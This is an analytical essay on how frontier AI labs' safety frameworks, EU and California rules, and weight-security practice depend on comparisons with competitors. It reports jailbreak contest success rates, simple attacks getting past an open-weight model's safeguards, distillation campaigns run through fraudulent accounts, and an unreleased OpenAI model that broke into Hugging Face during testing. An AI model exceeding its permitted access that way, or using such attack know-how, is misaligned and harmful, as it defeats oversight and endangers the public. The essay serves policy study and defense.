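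Rankings can go out of date even if no new model appears. The biosecurity group SecureBio repeatedly tests models from ten developers with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that most scores barely changed between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to about 57 percent. A company that relies on being stricter than its competitors would have to keep checking whether it still is.

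### Misusers who keep trying

The $14,000 that FAR.AI estimated for the best models is a lot of money for most people who might misuse a chatbot, but very little for an organized group. On RAND's scale, which was designed for theft but is a rough guide here, a professional opportunist can spend up to $10,000 on an operation and a criminal syndicate up to $1 million. FAR.AI's result suggests that the best safeguards might stop the opportunist, but it doesn't show whether they would stop the syndicate.

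The estimate also assumes that the attacker puts in little effort. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of successful attacks about tenfold for some models.

Persistence can make up for a low success rate. Gray Swan pays people to try to break models' safeguards in public contests. In its November 2026 contest, 11.4 percent of attempts succeeded against the easiest of 24 models to break, and 0.3 percent succeeded against the hardest. If attempts are independent, a misuser has an even chance of at least one success after about 6 tries on the easiest model and about 230 on the hardest. Many casual misusers would switch models long before 230 tries. A team that needs the hardest model in particular would keep going, and after 1,000 tries it would have a 95 percent chance of having succeeded at least once.

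Unlike with a thief, the company can watch the team's attempts. If it notices the team and shuts it out after 50 tries, there is about a 14 percent chance that the team has already succeeded. If it does so after 10, the chance is 3 percent. These figures hold only if the team can't come back under another name and needs just one success, though a complicated project might need many.

Against a team like this, a ranking of safeguards is of limited use. The company needs to know how many attempts the team can make before somebody notices, and how likely the team is to succeed in that time, neither of which depends on its competitors' safeguards.

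### When only one model has the capability

Comparison with competitors is also useless when none of them has a similarly capable model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. Anyone it refused had no equally good model to turn to, so its marginal risk was close to its total risk.

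Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organizations. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that the aim was to give defenders a head start, and that OpenAI had a parallel program called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic also provided $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

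Some observers thought the restrictions were already pointless by June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that seemed to match one of Anthropic's less restricted models on agentic tasks. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) appeared a few days later.

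This was probably a few months early for cyber capability. AISI estimated in July that GLM-5.2 was level with closed models released four to seven months before it, which were older than Mythos Preview. In June, criminals still couldn't download a model with Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities.

By September, an attacker without access to Mythos Preview could nearly match it with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model was also strong at building complete attacks. It scores 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165. So the restricted release gave defenders at least five months, during which Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. How much that helped depends on how many were fixed in time.

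AISI also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which dates from June, so the gap was again about five months.

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple attacks got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai says it built in protections, including systems that screen risky requests and training to reject malicious tasks. Critics reply that such protections are hard to enforce once anyone can download and alter the model. That objection would apply even if Z.ai's safeguards were as good as Anthropic's.

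Z.ai also objects to restricted releases in general, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools for cyber defense, not just the customers of a few companies. A restricted release delays attackers, but it also delays every defender who isn't in the program, including some who maintain software that millions of people use.

### The campaigns to copy leading models

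Unlike most people who misuse a model, a distiller can't settle for an ordinary substitute, because he wants to train his own model on the answers of a better one.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities through distillation (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

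| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Working as an agent, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent and using tools |

Anthropic says all three targeted the abilities that most distinguished Claude from other models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer that only wanted many reasonably good answers would have had little reason to switch so quickly.

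Stricter safeguards at Anthropic than at its competitors would probably not have diverted these developers to those competitors, because they seem to have been targeting them already. Anthropic traced some of the campaigns with the help of other companies that had seen the same actors on their own services. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that OpenAI told a congressional committee about similar activity by DeepSeek employees, and that Google's threat researchers documented attempts to copy Gemini. A distiller can learn from several models at once, so it still has a reason to collect one company's answers when it already has another's.

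Closing accounts didn't stop the campaigns either. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, so losing one account made very little difference. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

Just Security concludes that the companies' own defenses can't deter distillation, because developers can expect to gain a lot from it and lose almost nothing. It recommends that the US government penalize the developers, first by restricting their access to American technology and eventually by cutting them off from the American financial system. These penalties might work better than account bans, but Chinese technology companies under earlier restrictions set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and China could retaliate by limiting exports of critical minerals.

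Anthropic is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. If that works, it would lower the value of a successful attack, which most security measures can't do.

This information comes mainly from the companies that say they were the victims. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Its evidence that the campaigns took place is fairly detailed, but it is much harder to tell how much they helped. Just Security accepts that outsiders can't easily measure how much any one campaign improved the resulting model.

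If distillation did help a lot, it also weakened closed developers' safeguards against other kinds of misuse. Moonshot AI, one of the three accused developers, makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, currently the most capable open-weight model. If copying shortened the wait for an open-weight model with a dangerous capability from six months to five, every closed developer's safeguards on that capability lost about a sixth of their value.

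## Reading the comparisons with competitors in safety policies and rules

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set the protections a model must have based on its capabilities. Several of these policies let the company consider other developers' models when deciding how much protection is enough. Google can use such a comparison to accept less security than it recommends, while Anthropic needs its board's approval before relying heavily on one.

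Companies revise these policies often, so the first thing to check is the date. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed July's version 3.4 as current on December 2. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document.

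### Where to look for a comparison

A comparison with competitors can affect whether a company treats a model as dangerous, how much protection the company requires, and whether it can go ahead without that protection. Readers can find these comparisons by searching for terms such as "marginal," "baseline," "similar capabilities" and "publicly available models."

To judge whether a model is dangerous, a company has to estimate how much more a person could do with it than without it. The three leading companies use fixed baselines for this comparison, at least for some weapons. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline for misuse. For help with new kinds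 of weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The fixed date matters because small increases in risk add up. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by 5 percentage points over the previous model, and a company treats a rise of 20 points as dangerous. The fourth model would count as dangerous against a fixed baseline, but no model ever would if the company compared each one only with the model before it.

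Microsoft and Meta both use moving baselines in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information currently available, including open-weight models. Meta's highest risk category covers models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, so a model might stay out of that category because another one already enables the same scenario. Under both policies, a competitor's release can make a company's own model look less dangerous even though the model hasn't changed.

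### Google can match the security of similar models

Google defines "critical capability levels," at which a model could cause severe harm if it had no protections. It recommends a security level for each, based on RAND's scale. Google created level 2+ by extending RAND's SL2 to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The added measures might include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and exercises that imitate skilled hacking groups.

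| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the people it would help most are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft |
| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defenses and social adaptation probably make stronger security not worth its cost to innovation |
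| Systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society has other defenses |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, but much of the speedup would come from systems built around the model |
| Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 | Someone with enough computing power could soon reach much more dangerous capabilities |

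The limited skills of the people likely to misuse a model for weapons are a weak reason to choose a lower security level. Google's reasoning rests on the assumption that these people would have to steal the model themselves. But a capable criminal group could steal the weights and publish them, making them available to people with few resources.

Google is more candid in its reasoning about cyberattacks. It accepts that a state may want the model, but recommends a security level that isn't meant to stop a state, because it thinks the extra security would cost too much. This cost-benefit judgment would be the same if Google had no competitors.

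Google can consider competitors' security when it decides whether to go ahead with a model. It can go ahead if its own security reaches the recommended level, or if it judges a lower level adequate, for example because that level matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks. It can also go ahead if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

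This option applies even to models that can do the work of a research team, for which Google recommends SL4. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had such models. Recent security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so Google could match them at SL3 and go ahead. But SL3 isn't meant to stop states, so all three companies would be exposed to the attackers that most want these models.

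The clause is also vague about which models Google has to match. If three similar models have security at levels 2, 3 and 4, Google would need level 4 under a strict reading, to match or exceed all of them, but only level 2 under a lenient one, to match any of them. Google also has little way of knowing how well its competitors protect their weights, since most defenses against theft are hidden. The clause doesn't require Google to announce that it relied on such a comparison.

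Google can also lower the recommended level, for example when a model's capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, because stronger security would then bring little benefit. This argument is sound if the other model's weights are free to download, but less convincing if that model is available only through its developer's service. A thief would still have to steal its weights, and a state might steal both models.

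For misuse, Google can consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their safeguards work. If a competitor's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google doesn't mention this factor when it lists what it might consider for models that speed up AI research, but the list only gives examples, so Google could still consider it.

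A 2025 version of the framework said that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. That would have let Google abandon the whole framework if others didn't follow. The 2026 version has no such general condition and applies the comparison with competitors to decisions about particular models. Google still says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire field adopts them.

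The newer wording is narrower and probably better, because it shows which decisions the comparison affects. But Google may also find it easier to invoke. Abandoning its framework would have attracted a lot of attention, whereas Google can judge one model's security adequate without anyone outside the company noticing.

### OpenAI can lower its safeguards after a competitor's release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical, for capabilities that could cause severe harm. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

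Another developer might produce a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it could then require less of its own models in the same area, under four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

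The fourth condition is weak by itself. If the competitor's safeguards stop 5 percent of harmful requests, OpenAI would meet this condition by stopping 10 percent. The second condition does more to limit the clause. Suppose 1,000 people would use OpenAI's model to do harm if it had no safeguards, but only 800 of them would bother to use the competitor's instead. Removing the safeguards would then help 200 more people do harm. OpenAI would have to argue that these 200 don't meaningfully add to the risk, which would be very hard if they wanted biological weapons.

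The duty to announce the change is an advantage over Google's clause, because outsiders could challenge OpenAI's reasoning and check part of it. Independent groups such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan already test how well companies' safeguards resist misuse, so OpenAI couldn't easily claim to be stricter than a competitor if it wasn't.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without meeting the four conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. If the committee thought this risk was high, it could approve weaker safeguards in an ordinary review. OpenAI wouldn't have to call this an adjustment, so readers should look for this reasoning in the evidence it publishes with each model.

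The committee only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. The four conditions don't require any additional approval.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI could also use the clause to weaken its protection against theft, because the framework sometimes counts security controls as safeguards and sometimes lists them separately. Even if the clause allowed it, weakening them would be hard to justify. A competitor's careless release gives people who want to misuse AI another model, but a state that wants OpenAI's better model still has a reason to steal it.

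### Security without a named attacker

OpenAI requires a long list of security practices for High models, including layered defenses, strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and outside audits. OpenAI says these practices protect against "external and internal adversaries" but doesn't specify how capable those adversaries are.

xAI's August 2025 framework is less detailed but easier to test in this respect. xAI says its security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information. Microsoft's 2025 framework calls for protecting high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. A reader can tell that neither company promises to stop a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI's list doesn't allow even that conclusion. It might describe a company that could keep out a state, or one that could barely keep out a criminal gang.

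In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its security section covers encryption of the weights, approval by several people before anyone gets access, staff screening, and certification under international standards. This policy also fails to specify an attacker or a RAND level.

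Certification doesn't fill this gap. An auditor can confirm that a company restricts access and reviews its logs, but a thief needs to find only one weakness. A company could pass every audit and still have its weights stolen by an attacker the auditors never considered.

The governance framework has no equivalent of the four conditions. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. As worded, this rule doesn't change if a competitor releases a model carelessly. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable and gives no numerical limit.

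### What happened when OpenAI reached its own highest threshold

The 2025 framework is strictest about Critical models. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI hadn't specified any when it published the framework, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

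In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One of its unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents both as signs of growing risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of training and said the Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

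On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, says the company is also working on a framework for its training safeguards. The four conditions come from the 2025 text, so anyone relying on them should check whether the rewritten version keeps them.

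These events show a weakness in any policy based on thresholds, because a threshold triggers protection only if the company recognizes that a model has reached it. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as its chief scientist told reporters, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

They also show why companies want to be able to consider their competitors. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring increases the computing power the company needs by roughly 20 percent. If a training run would otherwise cost $100 million in computing, the monitoring adds about $20 million that a less careful competitor doesn't have to spend. Despite this expense, OpenAI now requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on its most capable models.

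### Anthropic started with commitments that didn't depend on competitors

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the policy defined capability levels and the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each one. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. This standard was absolute because it applied regardless of what other companies did.

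Anthropic called the sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 security standard required protection against attackers such as criminal groups and state programs that use broad, untargeted attacks, but it excluded state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic.

The standard distinguished opportunistic attackers from those with a specific target, even among states. An intelligence service trying many companies to see which it could break into should have failed, but the standard did not cover the same service if it wanted Claude in particular. An absolute standard like this can be useful and still leave out the attacker who matters most to a company with a leading model.

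Anthropic also published some of its plans for meeting the standard, including planting fake model weights to detect intruders (Anthropic, 2026). A thief therefore knows that some of the weights may be fake but not which ones, which gives the company something like LoJack's advantage.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped distillation from the attacks that its lower standard, ASL-2, had to withstand. It reasoned that models under that standard weren't yet capable enough to be dangerous. Sixteen months later, it accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. The reasoning may have been right about catastrophic harm, which the policy is meant to prevent, but distillation turned out to be a serious problem for other reasons.

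Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning very capable employees working for a state. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

In the policy's changelog, Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. It thought the danger from weapons came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from someone finding a reliable way around the safeguards than from someone stealing the weights. It also thought the few employees capable of stealing the model didn't significantly affect the risk.

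The first reason is plausible, because far more people can attack a model's safeguards than can reach its weights. The second is weaker, because one employee who publishes the weights gives everyone a copy without safeguards. The number of possible thieves is therefore a poor guide to how many people could end up using the model. Having few possible thieves does make theft less likely, but how much less likely depends on how sure the company can be of each person.

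None of these changes involved a comparison with competitors. A company can weaken an absolute standard by removing attackers from the list it covers, so a reader should check the exclusions and the changelog as carefully as any clause about competitors.

### Why Anthropic changed its approach in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, replaced the earlier commitments. Anthropic says the old policy aimed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. It now argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet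 but is likely enough to prepare for.

The current version therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The table compares the two for three of the policy's capability thresholds.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
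| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, through either misuse or theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Protection against well-resourced groups, probably with security around SL4 |
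| Replace Anthropic's researchers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Carry out ambitious security research, monitor all critical AI development, and publish the findings after outside review | Protection against leading states and against insiders with the highest access, probably with security around SL4 |

The difference between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is largest for new weapons. It recommends security around SL4, which is meant to stop most ordinary state operations, but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whose original security standard did not cover targeted state attacks. Anthropic's actual security may be better than it promises, but a reader judging the commitment should still use the middle column, because Anthropic explicitly declines to guarantee what is in the right-hand column.

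Anthropic also says that developers who follow a credible set of industry rules wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Such rules could protect developers from commercial rivals, but not from states or criminals who don't follow them.

Anthropic's argument for the change is stronger for pauses than for security. A company that stops developing models falls behind, but it can keep developing them while it improves the protection of its weights, though more slowly and at greater expense. That protection benefits the public less if a thief could get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, which isn't possible when Anthropic's model is well ahead.

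### Limits on Anthropic's use of marginal risk

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models already pose similar risks, it has to explain in the report how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It also has to describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

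Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk that already exists. This helps prevent misleading comparisons, because a company that reported only marginal risk could call a model low-risk when several competitors had released equally dangerous ones.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both explicitly approve it too. Google and OpenAI don't require a similar approval for their clauses. But someone at Anthropic has to decide whether the role was major, and the board may have the same commercial interest in going ahead as the managers who proposed it.

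### Three situations in which competitors change Anthropic's obligations

The policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that meet the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

The strictest commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This comes close to the absolute standard that a company with the best model needs. But the obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even though a competitor's progress doesn't make Anthropic's weights any harder to steal.

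Under a different commitment, the comparison with competitors raises Anthropic's protection instead of lowering it. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk and delay its own models until it does.

This commitment requires evidence about all the relevant competitors, which may be hard to get. Suppose there are four, all of them careful, but Anthropic has only a 70 percent chance of finding strong evidence of this for each one. If the chances are independent, it has a 24 percent chance of finding strong evidence for all four. So in most cases the commitment wouldn't apply, even though every competitor was careful. Companies could improve these odds by publishing more about their protections or letting outsiders inspect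 them.

The remaining commitment covers any model. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic has to make a significant effort to match it. It doesn't have to delay a model while it does so.

The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to a delay if a competitor has an equally capable model with poor protections, or if the evidence is unclear. This may well be the most likely situation, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for changing the policy.

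Anthropic can still do more than the policy requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that companies need to slow down, though he still regards stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable. He also thinks a leading company can do more to raise standards at its competitors. But staying in the lead would keep Anthropic among the most attractive targets for a state, so this strategy makes absolute security more important.

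A voluntary pause is weaker evidence of future behavior than a binding commitment, because the company can end it at any time. But it does show that readers shouldn't treat a policy's minimum as a prediction of what the company will do.

### Legal rules in Europe and California

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must set a security goal specifying which attackers their measures should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, and account for the current and future capabilities of the company's models.

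This is the beginning of an absolute standard, but the company fills in most of the details. The Code doesn't set a RAND level or a maximum chance of theft. A developer that expects a foreign state to attack it should include that state among the attackers it defends against, but it has an incentive to expect weaker attackers.

The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This relative test, based on substitutes, has a better rationale than matching competitors' security, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when he can legally download a better one.

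The exemption could be unsafe if a company's model is weaker overall than a downloadable model but stronger at something dangerous. For example, it might be worse at coding, mathematics and writing but better at designing viruses. The exemption would then be safe only if the company compared that ability separately.

The exemption can also shorten how long a model needs protection. Open-weight models catch up sooner in general ability than in cyber capabilities, so a company that compares general ability might stop protecting a model several months before equivalent cyber capabilities are freely available.

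California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased model weights against internal and external parties. The law doesn't specify how strong an attacker the security must withstand, or how reliably, so each company chooses its own standard.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form, but only if the source is not an AI model of this general kind. A company can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a competitor's chatbot. Without this condition, each developer could excuse a dangerous answer by citing another developer's model.

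Both laws can cover smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. The threshold in the OpenAI governance framework is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the threshold in the Preparedness Framework is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that killed 200 people would count under the governance framework but not under the Preparedness Framework.

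OpenAI identifies the governance framework as the one it publishes under California's law, and Anthropic says it deals with such legal requirements in separate documents. A regulator may therefore find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework or the Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers need both kinds of document to learn what a company must do as well as what it says it will do.

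| Policy or rule | Attacker it specifies | Relative clause | Limit on that clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Depends on the recommended level: insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at 2+, most ordinary state operations at 4 | Security below the recommended level can be enough if it matches or exceeds that of similar models | Google must judge the security adequate, but the clause doesn't require it to say so publicly |
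| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | External and internal adversaries of unspecified strength | OpenAI can lower safeguards if another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable ones | The four conditions, including public acknowledgment and staying stricter than the other developer |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Insiders and outsiders of unspecified strength | None that lowers safeguards because of a competitor | Not applicable |
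| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Ranges from individuals and small teams to leading states, but only as industry recommendations | Anthropic can go ahead partly because other models already pose similar risks | It must disclose significant absolute risk, and the board and the Trust must approve if the comparison plays a major role |
| EU Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other attackers the company expects | No security commitment for a model less capable than one anyone can download | The downloadable model must actually be more capable |
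| California's SB 53 | Internal and external parties of unspecified strength | Excludes risk from information already available in similar form | The other source can't be an AI model of the same general kind |

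## What happens when every company measures itself against the others

If several companies have similarly dangerous models, a single theft from any of them is enough to cause about the same harm to the public. The public's safety therefore depends heavily on the least secure company, while each company mainly needs to avoid being that company.

In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind called protecting weights a "collective-action problem" because one developer's security loses much of its social value if the rest of the field doesn't adopt similar measures.

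### Varian's three cases

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian distinguishes three ways a group's protection can depend on its members' efforts and illustrates them with the walls of a city.

| Case | What decides the group's protection | Varian's example | Closest match among AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of everyone's effort | One wall, as strong as the builders' combined work makes it | Pooling reports of attacks |
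| Weakest link | The smallest effort anyone makes | One wall, only as good as its lowest point | Protecting the weights of similarly dangerous models |
| Best shot | The largest effort anyone makes | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | Security research that the discoverer shares |

If someone will try every service until one helps him, only the weakest company's safeguards against misuse matter. But some people give up after a refusal or two, so each company's safeguards also add to the total protection.

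In Varian's model, a party's effort x costs c per unit, and the party receives a benefit v if the defense holds. Its expected payoff is P × v − c × x, where P is the chance that the defense holds. Depending on the case, P rises with the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts.

When security depends on the sum of everyone's effort (total effort) or on the largest single effort (best shot), the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. This describes shared security research reasonably well. The company with the most to gain pays for a new defense, and its competitors copy it. That company will still do too little research, because it ignores what the others gain.

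In the weakest-link case, nobody can rely on the others in this way, because one low point is enough to let the enemy in. But nobody benefits from building higher than the lowest point, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the limit for everyone. Varian finds that when costs differ, protection gets worse as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost of effort.

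Varian's assumption that everyone behind the wall suffers if it falls is only partly true of AI companies. If a thief steals company B's weights, company A still has its own model and may even gain customers. A's position is closer to the weakest-target game that Grossklags and colleagues studied, in which the least protected player loses and the rest are unharmed. A could still suffer if the thief used B's model to attack it, or if the theft led to new restrictions on the whole industry, but it would bear only a small part of the harm. The public is in a weakest-link game, because a theft from the least protected company can harm everyone.

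### How the risk adds up

If five companies each have a 10 percent chance of having their weights stolen over some period, and the thefts are independent, the chance that all five keep their weights is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. The chance of at least one theft is then 41 percent. The table compares this with other combinations, also assuming independence.

| Chance of theft at each of five companies | Chance of at least one theft |
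|---|---|
| 10% at all five | 41% |
| 2% at one, 10% at the other four | 36% |
| 2% at all five | 10% |
| 2% at four, 30% at the fifth | 35% |
| 0% at four, 30% at the fifth | 30% |
| 2% at four, 10% at the fifth | 17% |

Four careful companies and one careless one leave the public almost as exposed as five mediocre ones. Perfect security at the four careful companies would lower the overall risk only from 35 to 30 percent, but reducing the careless company's own risk from 30 to 10 percent would lower the overall risk to 17 percent.

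Thefts at different companies probably aren't independent. If all five companies use the same flawed software, a thief who can rob one can rob them all. If each company has a 10 percent chance of being robbed, the chance of at least one theft could then be as low as 10 percent, though the thief would get five models. The chance could be as high as 50 percent if thieves never rob more than one of the five in the same period.

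Attackers who switch targets cause a bigger problem. Suppose a thief has time for one attempt and a 10 percent chance of success against any of the five companies. If he picks one at random, each company has a 2 percent chance of losing its weights, and the public faces a 10 percent chance of a theft. Company A then improves its security enough to cut his chance of success there to 2 percent. If he notices, he picks from the other four instead. A is then safe from him, but each of the others has a 2.5 percent chance of losing its weights, and the public's risk is still 10 percent. That risk would fall to 2 percent only if all five companies improved as much as A did.

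Better security at one company can even increase the overall risk of theft. Suppose A's model is worth four times as much to a thief as B's, but either could help someone make a biological weapon. The thief has a 10 percent chance of success at A and a 30 percent chance at B, and both attempts cost the same. He targets A because its expected value to him is higher (0.4 versus 0.3, counting B's model as worth 1). If A cuts his chance to 2 percent, he switches to B, and the chance that he steals a dangerous model rises from 10 to 30 percent.

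These examples assume that the attacker always moves from A to B, but many ordinary criminals give up, and a state may not accept B as a substitute. The examples show that a lower risk at A isn't evidence of a lower risk to the public, not that A should have left its security as it was.

### Why matching can settle at any level

Suppose five companies each promise only to be at least as secure as the others. Together, these promises require equal security but not any particular level of it. The companies would keep them if all five were at SL4, RAND's level for stopping most ordinary state operations, or if all five were at SL2, which is meant to stop professional opportunists.

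Varian's weakest-link case has the same property. Any common level of effort is stable, from zero up to the highest level the least motivated party would choose. A party that raises its level alone spends money without making the group safer, and one that lowers its level loses protection it values more than the savings. A group can therefore stay at a low level even though every member would prefer a higher one.

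In Grossklags and colleagues' version of the weakest-link game, high levels of protection are also fragile. Even a small chance that one player will make no effort gives the others less reason to make any, and this gets worse as the group grows. If each player has a 5 percent chance of doing nothing, the chance that at least one does nothing is 23 percent among five players and 64 percent among twenty. The players then stop paying for protection and buy self-insurance instead. AI companies can't insure the public against a stolen model, so their equivalent would be to spend less on security.

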